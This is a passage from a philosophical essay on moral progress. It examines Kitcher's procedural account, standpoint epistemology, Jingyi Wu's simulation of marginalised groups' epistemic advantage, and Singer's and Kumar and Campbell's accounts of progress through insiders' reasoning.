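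This protection is incomplete. When most wives take paid work, a family living on one wage may find it harder to afford a house, and a woman who liked the old arrangement has lost something she valued. Women in Britain and the United States organised against female suffrage, and the reformers who won overruled them about the rules of their own society. If the reviewers discount such women's objections as false consciousness, they are dismissing what people say because of who they are, as Kitcher accuses insiders of doing.

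Reviewers also cannot dismiss a belief just by showing that it came from a bad upbringing. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) draws on the philosopher Raymond Geuss to criticize Kitcher in detail on this point. People may admit that they acquired a conviction under coercion but insist that they would have come to it anyway in complete freedom. To refute them, a critic has to show that the conviction would not survive a better conversation.

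A critic can often use facts to show that people are under false consciousness. Suppose women accept their exclusion from universities because they believe women can't master the subjects. The belief helps to maintain the exclusion, which keeps women from testing it. Kitcher's requirement of good information would expose the problem. The hard case is a woman who knows all this and still thinks that a woman's place is at home. To call her deceived, the critic would need a view about what is good for her that she doesn't share. An experiment may change her mind, but if it doesn't, Kitcher has no obvious ground for saying that she is still under false consciousness.

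### Slaveholders and other aggrieved people

Anyone can resent a rule, so Kitcher needs a way to tell which complaints deserve a remedy. Planters resented the campaign to free the people they enslaved. Someone who despises gay people may resent a law that lets them marry, and may feel that nobody in power listens to him. Under Kitcher's first principle, both complaints are provisionally moral problems. Kitcher can't simply pick the complaints of the oppressed, because people also disagree about who is oppressed.

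Kitcher requires good information, which rules out some complaints. A demand to expel immigrants because they cause most crime fails if they don't. But his main answer is mutual engagement. A planter who really tried to see slavery as the people he owned saw it, and who wanted an outcome they could accept, could not go on demanding to keep them. The enslaved would have to sympathise with him too, and they might agree that he should not starve, but they could not be expected to agree that he should own them.

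But the planter's whole case was that the enslaved were not his equals, so accepting the conditions of the conversation means giving up that case before anyone speaks. If he refuses them, he can't take part, although the conversation is supposed to include everyone with a stake. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, raises this tension between including everybody and requiring participants to be virtuous.

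So the egalitarian result does seem to enter as a premise. Kitcher would say that he took his conditions from history, just as scientists learned to make trials blind from trials that had gone wrong. But he took them from the history of abolition, women's emancipation and gay rights, which he had already judged to be progress. He writes that something close to the ideal conversation appears if one compresses the history and focuses "only on the heroes", but a slaveholder would have chosen different heroes.

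Kitcher's account of early human life can't supply the premise independently either. He supposes that early bands settled their rules in discussions among rough equals, much as the !Kung of southern Africa do. Thomas (2014), in *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors*, points out that many Native American societies at the time of European contact were highly stratified and kept whole classes of adults out of such discussions. He thinks many prehistoric societies were probably unequal too.

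The circularity matters less to a reader who is sure that slavery was wrong and wants help with a question she is unsure about. She can reasonably use a method built from cases she trusts, but that method gives a convinced slaveholder no reason to change his mind. The premise also settles much less in disputes about issues other than slavery. Nobody can engage with a man as an equal and claim to own him, but two people who fully accept each other as equals can still disagree about how many immigrants to admit.

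Even complaints that pass a test may not all be satisfied. *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (Haslanger 2020) discusses consciousness raising, in which people examine their situation together and arrive at a criticism of it. Haslanger warns that not everything that looks like consciousness raising is warranted. When it is, the group gains a claim on others, though other considerations can outweigh it. She adds that warranted claims can conflict, so some people will lose even after a legitimate democratic process. Kitcher asks participants to aim for an outcome that all can accept, but when warranted claims conflict, there may not be one.

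### Jaeggi, Dewey and the price of a neutral test

The critical theorist Rahel Jaeggi tries to do without an egalitarian premise. In *Progress and Regression*, which appeared in English in 2025, she judges a change by how it comes about. A society makes progress when it learns from its crises, and it regresses when it shuts itself off from experience. Jaeggi hopes this will let her condemn Nazism without ranking all societies by how closely they resemble the modern West.

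Fuerstein doubts that she can recognise learning without first deciding what is right. Supporters of Donald Trump, or of the German party AfD, would say that they have learned from experience that mass immigration failed, and that they are the ones facing the facts. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously mistaken. But his reasons for calling this unlearning are that their factual claims are false and their moral views wrong, and neither reason is about the process by which they reached those views.

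Jaeggi replies that such movements deny reality, for instance by treating traditional gender roles as natural. But Fuerstein notes that a person can accept that gender roles are a human invention and still prefer to live in a society that keeps them. Such a person is not denying reality, so the remaining disagreement is about what kind of society is good.

He thinks Dewey handles these cases better because Dewey is open about his values. On Fuerstein's reading, a society progresses when its members become more satisfied with their social order after thinking about it with good information and sympathy for one another. This is an outcome, although different societies can reach it in different ways. A white nationalist's frustration is real and counts, but Dewey hypothesizes that white nationalist demands would not survive in a community where people talked to one another as equals and got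 their facts right.

That is partly a prediction about how people would behave, and it could be false. Some people might listen carefully to immigrants for years and still want fewer of them. Dewey's commitment to equality, as Fuerstein admits, is a starting assumption rather than a prediction. Fuerstein also accepts the uncomfortable consequence that the test will rank Sweden above Pakistan on gender equality, and that Western countries will often come out ahead. He calls this a weak form of hegemony and insists that it does not justify coercion.

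Kitcher's conversation closely resembles Dewey's community, so he could answer the circularity objection in the same way. He would admit that everyone's complaints have equal weight at the outset, and defend that as a moral commitment. But he would then have to give up the hope, which Anderson shares, of judging a change by a process both sides could recognise as fair.

Fuerstein's analysis also bears on false consciousness. He says that the main reply open to conservatives who accept moral equality is that members of an aggrieved group are wrong about what they need and would flourish if they embraced tradition more deeply. Liberals reply that people's considered judgments about their own lives have authority, unless there is reason to think that they are deluded. But a reformer who tells contented women that they are deceived is using that exception, and her reasoning has the same form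 as the conservative's. The main difference is that she wants to give the women an option they may ignore, while the conservative wants to deny people an option they are asking for.

A movement's grievances should also be judged individually, since a voter may be right that parliament ignores his town but wrong about who is to blame. Zurn (2020), in *Political Progress*, asks whether the recent success of populist parties is progress or regress, and notes that one could see it as a healthy challenge to elites who had stopped listening to the public.

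### Could following the right procedure be progress in itself?

If Kitcher can't justify his procedure by its results without assuming which results are good, he might say that the procedure is the only standard. Rawls used the term "pure procedural justice" for cases where a result is fair only because the procedure was. In a series of fair bets, for example, any distribution of the money that results is fair, because there is no separate fact about who ought to end up with it. A criminal trial is different because there is a fact about whether the defendant did it, and the jury can get it wrong. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* extends Rawls's idea to moral change and reads Kitcher as holding that a change is progress solely because the right conversation would produce and keep it.

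This would spare Kitcher the search for moral truths, but the paper identifies two obstacles. The first is that if a problem exists only when someone has a complaint that an ideal conversation would uphold, then a society in which nobody complains has no problem, and it is hard to see why it must hold periodic reviews. Kitcher can either give up the duty to review or appeal to a standard outside the procedure, such as the idea that confined lives are bad whether or not anyone minds. The paper favors giving up the duty, because people almost never discover a moral problem until somebody tells them about it.

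That seems too quick. Companies have their accounts audited without suspecting anyone of theft, because they know that theft can go unnoticed. A society that has found silent wrongs in its past has a similar reason to check for more, and well-informed participants in an ideal conversation might well adopt a rule of regular review. They would still need to say what the reviewers are looking for. The procedure can perhaps supply that standard if the reviewers are looking for complaints that people would make once they had better information, but not if they are looking for confinement that people would never come to object to.

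The other drawback concerns why progress matters. Rearranging a bookshelf may solve a problem, but nobody would call it moral progress. Kitcher traces the importance of morality to early humans' need for it, since they lived together but sympathised too little. If they needed to avoid quarrels, then morality serves convenience, and the abolition of slavery matters because it made life go more smoothly, which hardly anyone believes. If they needed to care more about other people for its own sake, the explanation already contains a moral ideal. Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, had similarly accused Kitcher of equivocating in an earlier book, *The Ethical Project*, about the original function of ethics.

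The paper's author remains hopeful about some version of the idea. People may make some moral facts true by taking part in a shared practice, just as they make it true that a piece of paper is money or that two people are married. But slaveholding was also a shared practice, and a defender of this approach would have to explain why that practice did not make slavery right.

### Habits that talk does not change

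Kellogg objects that even a well-run conversation may not move anyone. People's preferences rest on habits, and shared habits are hard to change by argument. When a St. Louis official refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, she took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine male justices ruled against her. Decades of speeches followed. During the First World War women moved into the workforce in large numbers, and it became harder to claim that they were too fragile for public life. The constitutional amendment that gave them the vote took effect in 1920.

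A commentator in Kitcher's own book concludes that much moral progress has come from the dominated eventually seizing power. Kellogg finds this no better an explanation than conversation, because it leaves out how the powerless manage to seize power and why their opponents' preferences change afterwards. He thinks conflict can change how both sides understand the problem.

Kellogg's example is assisted dying in the United States. Jack Kevorkian, a doctor, built a device that let patients end their own lives, and in 1999 a court convicted him of homicide. Opponents and supporters had argued in the abstract about autonomy and the right to life. Kellogg thinks the prosecution pushed them towards more practical questions, and many places now permit assisted death under specific conditions. The case fits his point, but the change also depended a good deal on discussion. Kevorkian's defiance forced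 people to pay attention to the issue, and they then spent years discussing what the conditions should be.

Thomas made a related criticism of Kitcher's earlier essays, which he thought relied too much on thought experiments and imagined spectators. Dewey thought that people form habits by dealing with their surroundings, and Thomas concluded that reformers should change those surroundings in addition to talking. Kitcher's later work partly answers this criticism. He wants schools to train children to take up other people's perspectives, and the experiments he borrows from Mill and Taylor would actually put women into new occupations.

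Somebody would have to pay for such schools and permit such experiments, though. Kitcher thinks his method would have corrected the error of excluding the suffragists, but in 1872 the same men who would not let Virginia Minor vote had the authority to decide whether to adopt it.

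## What the oppressed are better placed to know: standpoint theory

Everyone's complaint has equal weight at the start of Kitcher's ideal conversation. Standpoint theorists don't object to that, but they expect people at the bottom of a social order to understand some things about it better than people at the top do. If they are right, a parliament that shuts out women or enslaved people is deciding their future without the people who best understand parts of their situation.

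Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, divides the theory into three claims:

- People's social position affects what they experience, and so shapes and limits what they know.
- Some positions of powerlessness bring an epistemic advantage, meaning that they put people in a better position than others to know something.
- Nobody gets a standpoint automatically. A standpoint is a critical understanding of the social order, and people achieve it by struggling and reflecting together.

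Toole gives the example of a city that hires a planner to make a block accessible to people with physical disabilities. The planner is officially the expert, but if she has no disability, someone who does may know better what needs to change.

The idea began with Karl Marx and his followers, who thought factory workers were better placed than factory owners to see that the owners were exploiting them. Feminist scholars noticed that this analysis left out the cooking, cleaning and childcare that made factory work possible. In 1983 Nancy Hartsock argued that women's lives gave them a privileged view of male supremacy. Sandra Harding held that research starting from marginal lives produces knowledge that is "less partial and distorted". Patricia Hill Collins described Black women as "outsiders within". A Black maid in a white household, for instance, could observe the family closely without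 belonging to it.

Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, gives three reasons why powerlessness can be a source of knowledge. First, people with little power see how others enforce the social order, because they are punished when they step out of their roles. A woman whose colleagues call her shrill whenever she argues has evidence that her quiet role is not simply natural. Second, powerless people notice when what others say about them conflicts with what they know about themselves. Third, they have an incentive to find out what is wrong with the social order, while those who benefit from it have an incentive not to look.

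These tendencies don't always hold. The philosopher Lidal Dror points out that oppressed people may also believe the ideology that justifies their position, or suffer from false consciousness. Oppression can keep people out of school, and getting through the day may leave them little energy to analyse their situation. Toole accepts all this but replies that oppressed people will still tend to have more evidence about their oppression and stronger motives for understanding it.

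Toole also thinks critics and defenders have often confused a social position with a standpoint. A woman may notice sexism because of her position, but it takes more work to understand how sexism affects the way colleagues receive her ideas or which research questions they consider worth asking. Toole compares consciousness raising to the training that turns someone into an expert.

### From social facts to moral knowledge

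A factory worker might know better than the owner how the factory works without knowing better what justice requires. Dular (2023), in *Standpoint Moral Epistemology*, argues that marginalised people have an advantage in moral knowledge too. She thinks they have better access to evidence and are more likely to have three skills that moral knowledge requires: telling which considerations matter morally, judging how much each one matters, and using the concepts that bear on moral questions.

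The experiments in free labour illustrate sorting, or deciding which considerations are relevant. Freed families treated time together and control over their own work as relevant, while white observers counted only hours worked and sugar produced.

*Moral testimony and epistemic privilege* (Chamberlain, 2024) gives an example of weighing. While Chamberlain was teaching philosophy in an English prison, a prisoner said that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years, and that this was a real injustice. Chamberlain already knew that prison food was limited, but he learned that going without one cheap, ordinary food could matter much more than he would have guessed.

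Chamberlain also discusses someone who lacks the third skill, a character called Peter whom the philosopher Karen Jones invented. Peter sincerely opposes sexism and racism and can recognise flagrant cases. He can sometimes follow an explanation of a subtler case, but he can't identify new ones by himself. His female flatmates can, and they tell him that the three other men in the house are sexist and racist.

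Dular's claim is harder to believe because it covers moral knowledge in general, including moral facts that aren't about systems of domination. Being ignored for years may make someone a better judge of humiliation, but it is less clear why it would help her decide how much a promise to a dead friend should count. Tilton, following the philosopher Alison Wylie, treats the question of where marginalisation helps as empirical and warns against settling it by intuition. The standard cases of moral progress need only the narrower claim, since each concerned the treatment of the people who had the relevant experience.

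### A wrong without a name

Sometimes the people who have an experience lack a concept for it too. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker retells the story of Carmita Wood, who worked in a laboratory at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor there repeatedly touched and kissed her against her will. She became ill from the strain and eventually resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had to say why she had left. She had no accepted way to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed. Wood then met other women at the university who had similar stories. In 1975, while preparing to speak publicly about their experiences, the group settled on the phrase "sexual harassment".

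Fricker calls Wood's earlier situation hermeneutical injustice. People suffer it when they cannot understand an important part of their experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little part in shaping their society's concepts. The professor lacked the concept too, but he did not need it. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, note that behavior that looks like clumsy flirting to a man may stand out as harassment to a woman who deals with it every day.

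The story fits Toole's distinction between a position and a standpoint. Wood's position gave her the experience, but she and the others had to compare their experiences before they could see a pattern and name it. If someone had asked her a year earlier what was wrong at work, she might have described only an unpleasant man. An inquiry that collects individual complaints can therefore miss a wrong that people would describe clearly if they had first talked to each other.

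Once the women had the phrase, male judges and legislators could use it too. A well-meaning judge could in principle have invented it by connecting scattered stories about bad manners, romance and resignations, but nothing in his own working life gave him a reason to do so.

Coining a word does not guarantee that others will adopt it. Gaile Pohlhaus uses the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases in which powerful people refuse to learn concepts that marginalised people have already developed. One example is a manager who has heard of the concept of harassment but still insists on calling such behaviour banter.

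### Ignorance that people maintain

Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, described a similar refusal on a much larger scale. He used the term "white ignorance" for the false beliefs and gaps in knowledge that white people have because of race. In his view, they have an interest in not knowing how their society treats others, and they protect their ignorance by dismissing the people who could correct it.

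One of his examples concerns Immanuel Kant, who admitted that a Black carpenter's remark might deserve consideration but then cited the man's colour as proof that it was stupid. Kant's mistake came from prejudice against the speaker, not from a lack of testimony. Fricker calls discounting a speaker for this reason testimonial injustice.

Speakers sometimes adapt to such hearers. When Ida B. Wells-Barnett campaigned against lynching in 1895, she took her evidence only from white sources. She may have done so because she expected white readers to distrust Black witnesses, although the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright prefers a statistical explanation. If the first explanation is right, white readers could have congratulated themselves on following the evidence without having to believe a Black person.

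Mills said explicitly that some white people overcome their ignorance about racism because of their particular histories. This makes his account less fatalistic than it may sound. It also makes it less forgiving, because nobody could blame a white person for not knowing about racism if being white made it impossible to know.

His account overlaps with Anderson's argument that power biases judgment. But Anderson mostly describes people with the power to command others, whereas a poor white farmer who commanded nobody could also have absorbed and passed on white ignorance. Ending slavery would remove the master's power but could leave this ignorance in place.

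### A model of who listens to whom

According to Mills, the dismissal went mainly in one direction. Black people often had to study white people to survive, while white people could ignore them. Jingyi Wu built a computer model to test whether this asymmetry could by itself give the ignored group better beliefs. She published it as *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (2022) and included it in her dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023).

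In the model, members of a community repeatedly choose between two options, A and B. Wu gives the example of consultants trying to explain why a company hired a candidate from a particular social group. Option A is the familiar explanation that the best candidate won, and option B is a newer explanation, that the hiring process was biased. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds more often, say 60 per cent of the time, but the members know only that its rate is either 60 or 40 per cent.

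Each simulation proceeds as follows:

1. Every member starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better.
2. Those who are more than 50 per cent confident try B, and the rest use A.
3. Members share their results.
4. Members revise their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and start again.

Suppose a member who is 70 per cent confident sees B succeed once. Her new confidence is

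(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78.

If B had failed, her confidence would have dropped to about 61 per cent. Three failures in a row would take it to about 41 per cent, and she would stop trying B. Using A produces no evidence about B, so if everyone in a community has given up on B, they can never discover their mistake.

Wu then divides the community into a dominant group and a marginalised group. The only difference is that marginalised members take everyone's results into account, while dominant members ignore results from outside their own group. She ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of 3 to 18 members.

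The marginalised group was more likely than the dominant group to learn that B was better, and it learned this faster. It was faster because its members had more results to learn from in each round. It was right more often because some simulations ended in a permanent split, where marginalised members were confident that B was better, but dominant members had all gone back to A and were ignoring the only people still testing B.

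Wu also compared the marginalised group with a community in which everybody listened to everybody. Members of both had the same amount of evidence available, yet the marginalised group found the truth more often. This is because if B has a run of bad luck early on and everyone hears about it at once, everyone may abandon B. In the divided community, dominant members hear less of the bad news, so some of them keep trying B, and the marginalised members can see those later results and return to B.

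It does not follow that ignoring people is good, because compared with the community in which everyone listened, the dominant group found the truth less often and the whole community was less accurate and slower.

The marginalised group's lead over the fully connected community sometimes disappears when B is so much better that everyone learns quickly. If dominant members discount the marginalised group's results instead of ignoring them, the two groups always end up agreeing, and the marginalised group's only advantage is that it gets there first. Wu also tried networks in which people mostly know members of their own group. When marginalised and dominant members had the same number of sources in these networks, the marginalised group was still right more often but generally took longer.

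The advantage also depends on access to the dominant group's evidence. Kevin Zollman, who introduced this kind of model to philosophy, points out in Wu and Zollman's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that the model does not apply to a group that lacks this access, for example because it is shut out of education. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Enslaved people learned a great deal about their owners by watching them, but they lacked the free access to the dominant group's results that the model assumes.

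Oppression has no role in the model beyond this pattern of listening. Wu notes that the model would apply equally well to industrial scientists if they read academic papers but kept their own results secret, and the companies would then have the advantage. The simulations therefore do not support Hartsock's idea that women learn about society from the work they do. They offer a separate reason why an ignored group might know more, and Wu claims only that this is one possible route to the advantage.

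For moral questions, Wu's most serious simplification is to assume that both groups agree on what counts as success, because planters and freed people did not. Wu also assumes that members of the dominant group want to know whether B is better, but a slaveholder had a great deal to lose if free labour worked. Adding self-interest to the model would probably make the dominant group learn even less. The model is more useful for studying the factual beliefs that supported slavery, such as the belief that Black people could not manage their own lives, than for studying what justice required.

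### Can the privileged learn it too?

Some standpoint theorists hold that only members of an oppressed group can achieve its standpoint. Collins wrote that the outlook arising from Black women's shared experience was unavailable to others. If people without the standpoint also miss something important, then privileged people face limits on their understanding that they can never overcome. Tilton calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, and thinks it gives privileged people an excuse to stay ignorant.

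Her counterexample is a pair of white American feminists, Susan Brownmiller and Gerda Lerner. Brownmiller's important insight, in 1975, was that rape was a means of controlling women and not just random violence. But she also relied on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, as Angela Davis pointed out. Lerner had already attacked that myth in 1972 and connected it with the myth that Black women were promiscuous. So whiteness can't have made Brownmiller's mistake inevitable, although it probably made it easier.

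Lerner also wrote that Black women had seen the connection between the two myths very clearly, and had been early leaders of the fight against lynching. The case shows that people can understand a form of oppression they don't suffer themselves, but it is weak evidence that Lerner would have done so without hearing from Black women. This is consistent with Tilton's view that marginalised people's experience is crucial for generating a standpoint, and that privileged people can then achieve it by starting from other people's experiences. They have to read, question stereotypes and talk to the people concerned, which is more than Tilton thinks many well-meaning people have done.

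Toole takes a similar position, which helps her answer an old objection to standpoint theory. Evidence is supposed to be open to everyone, but if only the oppressed could have the evidence for a claim about oppression, nobody else could check the claim. Toole replies that people who aren't marginalised can still reach the standpoint, although they lack the advantages of a marginalised position. Women's experiences can inform a man's feminist analysis if he makes the effort, just as a patient's experience can inform a doctor who has never had the disease.

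Walter and Mossner disagree. They think some knowledge of oppression consists partly in feeling. A woman may be uneasy about a sexist compliment even though she believes she ought to be flattered, and her unease can help her notice something her beliefs obscure. Tilton could accept this, but Walter and Mossner add that some of what people learn this way can't be separated from the feeling, so members of the dominant group can't fully acquire it.

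They may well be right that a man will never know exactly how such a compliment feels, but he could still know that it is demeaning and understand why women want it to stop. A legislator needs to know enough to see that a practice is wrong and roughly how to fix it. The evidence of people like Lerner suggests that others can learn this much, even if they can't learn everything the victims know.

### Listening without always deferring

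Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, distinguish two ways of deferring, or accepting other people's judgments as one's own. Most people defer to climate scientists because they lack the time to learn climate science, though they could in principle. "Pure" deference is for people who could not find out the truth even with unlimited time and effort. Privileged people have no general need for pure deference about oppression if they can achieve a standpoint, though readers sometimes take standpoint theory to mean that they should defer to the oppressed.

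Tilton and Toole think habitual deference would also do harm. People who always adopt someone else's verdict get no practice in asking critical questions, looking for evidence or extending their sympathy. Like Peter, they may end up with a list of correct verdicts but no idea how to judge a new case. Tilton and Toole therefore favour inclusion, where marginalised people take part in the inquiry.

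The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects that deference may go to the wrong people. In one example, a journalist named Helen had been preparing a story that involved Blackness, and she offered it to Táíwò, a professor, because she was not Black. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he grants that deference responds to real experiences of being silenced, and that it gives people attention and respect. But a privileged person can usually defer only to the members of a group she meets, who tend to be the best educated and best connected. A university that defers to its Black professors about poverty may hear very little from poor Black people.

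Members of an oppressed group also disagree with one another. Hartsock wrote about women's shared position, but Collins pointed out that white women's closeness to power could distort their view of women's oppression. Black women also differ by class, sexuality and disability. Standpoint theorists answer that people work out a standpoint from their varied experiences, so differences within a group add to the evidence. That answer is reasonable for a political movement with time to argue, but it is less helpful to an official who must decide this week whether to ban headscarves in schools. He can't settle the question by deferring to Muslim women, because he hears from them on both sides.

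Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) treats social position as a rough substitute for what matters, which is a person's experience, incentives and contacts. On this view, an inquirer who knows nothing else about two people should ask the one from the oppressed group. If she learns that one member of a minority has suffered discrimination and another has avoided it, she should give priority to the first. This partly answers Táíwò, because it gives her a reason to look beyond the people already in the room.

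David Borman, another philosopher, doubts that oppression deserves this special role. He thinks everyone understands their own interests best, so everybody should accept what others say about how things affect them. Chamberlain replies that Borman's examples, such as Native Americans judging whether a team's name is offensive, nearly all involve people who face discrimination. But Borman may have chosen those examples because those are the people others fail to listen to. A factory owner also knows his own interests, but he seldom has trouble getting legislators to hear them. So even if Borman is right, there is good reason to seek out the people whose interests are least familiar to those in power.

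Many philosophers are uneasy about taking moral beliefs on trust. Someone who merely accepts that an act is wrong may be unable to explain why, or to recognise a similar wrong elsewhere. Chamberlain agrees that understanding is better, but thinks it often starts with trust. Peter is more likely to learn what his flatmates can see if he first accepts that it is there. Chamberlain wants philosophers to begin by trusting marginalised people, then work with them to examine everyone's beliefs, including those the philosophers first took on trust.

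Sodoma (2024) reaches a similar position in *Testimony of Oppression and the Limits of Empathy*. Hearers should try to understand what a speaker tells them by empathising with her, but they shouldn't make their own understanding a condition of accepting it. Empathy is most likely to fail when the speaker's life is very different from the hearer's.

How much we trust a speaker should also depend on what she is claiming. The prisoner was well placed to say what his food was like and how much it mattered to him, but he had no special authority on what the prison could afford or whether eggs should come before medical care. Similarly, if enslaved people had told Condorcet that they would rather risk hunger than wait for decades, he should have believed them even if he couldn't imagine making that choice. He would not have had to accept every prediction they made about the sugar trade.

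## The case that insiders can reason their way to progress

Condorcet could have learned what enslaved people wanted by asking them. But he already believed that slavery violated their rights, and a defender of insider reasoning would say that he could have discovered his mistake by working out what that belief implied. On this view, testimony may speed up moral progress, but insiders who reason well can reach the same conclusions without it.

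### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) compares reasoning to an escalator. People who step onto it can't know where it will take them. His example is mathematics. Early humans who cut notches in sticks to keep count had no idea of square roots or prime numbers. But people who count will eventually add and divide, and division leads them to fractions. Historical accidents decided when and where someone made each advance, but the advances followed from the logic of number.

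Singer thinks ethics began in a similar way, with people in small groups asking each other for reasons. Suppose a woman takes nuts that others have gathered but lets nobody take hers. When the others ask why, she needs a reason the whole group could accept, not just that it suits her. She might say that the best warriors deserve the most nuts. This may be self-serving, but it commits her to taking fewer nuts when her fighting skills decline. Singer thinks even a pretence of impartiality gives later reasoners something to build on.

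For a long time, custom settles most moral questions. Singer concedes that customs can oppress whole groups, such as women or the poor, and that the oppressed often accept them as proper. Eventually someone like Socrates asks whether the customs are justified. Nobody can predict when such a person will appear or whether the authorities will silence him, but Singer thinks progress in the long run is no accident where people keep reasoning.

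Singer expects the questioning to lead to the principle of equal consideration of interests, which says that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. One way to apply it is to imagine living each affected person's life in turn and ask which decision one would prefer overall. In his example, he must choose between dinner with three friends and a visit to his father, who is ill in bed. He would enjoy the dinner more, but his father's disappointment would outweigh his extra enjoyment and his friends' mild regret combined, so he should make the visit.

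Singer defends the principle of equal consideration by eliminating rivals, such as a rule against ever lying. People who recommend that rule because it makes everyone better off already accept equal consideration. People who simply like it have a preference, which deserves no more weight than anyone else's equally strong preference. People who think it is true whatever anyone wants have to explain what such a truth is and how we could know it, and Singer thought nobody had done so.

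The last step now looks weaker, because Singer wrote in 2011 that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics. If there are such truths, a ban on lying could be one of them. Even if the argument works, it is about what morality a group of rational people would choose. Singer treats what is rational for an individual as a separate question, so a slaveholder could agree that his interests are no more important than anyone else's from an impartial point of view and still decide not to adopt it.

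Extending concern beyond the group is a further step, because a rule can be impartial among insiders and still leave everyone else unprotected. Singer quotes a biblical law that forbade Israelites to use one another as slaves but let them buy foreigners and pass these slaves on to their sons. Plato argued that Greeks should stop enslaving other Greeks in war, but he did not extend this to non-Greeks. Singer thinks reasoners will eventually see that these boundaries are arbitrary too. In a passage in Animal Ethics' *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), he writes that the only justifiable stopping place is to include every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

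However, the woman in his story about the nuts had to give a reason because the people she took from were members of the group and could demand one. Foreigners and slaves could make no such demand, so insiders had to raise the question for them. Singer's account of how ethics began therefore supports Anderson's view about as well as his own. He also thinks people are more likely to question their customs once they can see them from outside, as the Greeks could after learning how differently other nations lived, so even Socrates's kind of questioning may have owed something to outsiders.

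Some insiders did raise the question. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an essay that doubts the influence of philosophers, repeats Singer's account of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. Before the Reform Act of 1832, Bentham argued that all British men should have the vote. He told colleagues he would have included women but feared that ridicule would sink the whole proposal. He also wrote several essays against making sodomy a crime but published none of them in his lifetime.

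Bentham is good evidence that a privileged man could reach conclusions about women and gay people that most of his society rejected, though we don't know whom he had listened to. But his conclusions changed very little at the time. The essay concludes that moral discovery and social change are entirely separate. A commenter reasonably replies that Bentham's case shows only that moral discovery can happen without social change, and that ideas may still influence what people do within the limits set by their economy.

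### Treating like cases alike

Few people reason from a principle as general as Singer's. The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give more credit to a more common habit they call consistency reasoning. Someone notices that she judges two cases differently, looks for a difference she considers morally relevant, and can't find one. To be consistent, she has to change one of her judgments. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May admit that people can easily bend general principles to suit themselves, as slaveholders did with the Golden Rule. Consistency reasoning starts instead from a reaction the person already has to a particular case.

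Kumar and Campbell (2023), in *Precis of A Better Ape*, apply this to the acceptance of gay people in North America and Europe over the past fifty years. Suppose a man thinks that gay people are morally inferior, and then learns that the brother he has always admired is gay. He could think less of his brother, or treat him as a special exception. But he knows a great deal about his brother and very little about gay people in general, so the general belief is easier to give up. If being gay is no reason to condemn his brother, it's no reason to condemn a stranger. As more people reason this way, coming out becomes safer, and more families learn that someone they love is gay. Kumar and May cite a very large study in which anti-gay bias fell by 33 percent in about a decade.

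This also helps explain why prejudice against gay people fell so fast. People can't usually see someone's sexual orientation, so they may admire a person before learning that he is gay. Gay people are also born into all kinds of families, whereas segregation keeps many Black and white Americans apart.

Anderson credits much of the same change to the coming-out movement, so the two accounts are closer than they appear. Kumar and Campbell also give former slaves a part in British abolition, because their testimony at public meetings helped white people see no relevant difference between the races. The accounts still differ on whether insiders need to hear from the excluded or only need the facts. The man could in principle have learned about his brother from a letter left on a table, but millions of people learned such facts because gay people chose to tell them, often at some risk.

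The facts are also hardest to get where the injustice is worst. For example, a society that keeps women out of school gives them little chance to show what they can do. Buchanan and Powell conclude that a society may have to reduce an injustice somewhat before its members can judge it properly.

Even someone who knows that others are suffering may feel no empathy for them. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's example of an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution. In an affectionate letter to her daughter, she mentioned that the authorities had put down a tax protest in the village next to the family estate. They had tortured the leader to death on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She thought this set a fine example. Buchanan and Powell blame extreme inequality for her lack of empathy. The villagers' protest had not taught her anything either, so her letter poses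 a difficulty for Anderson's view as well as Singer's.

Consistency can also make people worse. A man who realises that he has no good reason to treat pigs differently from dogs could decide to be kinder to pigs, or he could decide that it's fine to factory-farm dogs. May (2023), in *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, objects that Kumar and Campbell's model isn't inherently progressive. Kumar and Campbell think that people who are well informed about others, and who live in integrated and democratic societies, will usually resolve their inconsistencies in favor of inclusion. If they're right, much of the progress comes from the information and the integration.

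### Those who cannot speak

Most people who apply their moral views about dogs to pigs conclude that factory farming is wrong, and they can do this without pigs taking part in the argument. Kumar and May think many people become vegetarians this way. A friend points out that pigs are about as intelligent as dogs and feel pain as much, and over time it gets harder to find a difference that justifies treating them differently.

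Animals, infants and future people cannot testify, petition or strike, yet many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and neglect of children, and laws that protect the environment partly for people not yet born. None of these laws could exist if, as the strongest version of the inclusion view holds, only the protest of the wronged produced moral progress. Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, work on behalf of animals and future generations, and on this view that work could not produce moral progress either.

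The argument refutes the claim that moral progress comes only from including excluded voices. Anderson usually makes the weaker claim that the powerful seldom correct themselves without disruption, which a few exceptions don't refute. But if insiders could recognise the claims of infants who never protested, she needs a reason to think they could not have done the same for enslaved adults. Most of her evidence also comes from a single institution, slavery.

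Critics can add that argument is better than force at separating good causes from bad ones. Other things being equal, a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, but a boycott can work just as well for a bad cause. Anderson could answer that argument loses much of this advantage when everyone taking part has the same bias, as the slaveholders did.

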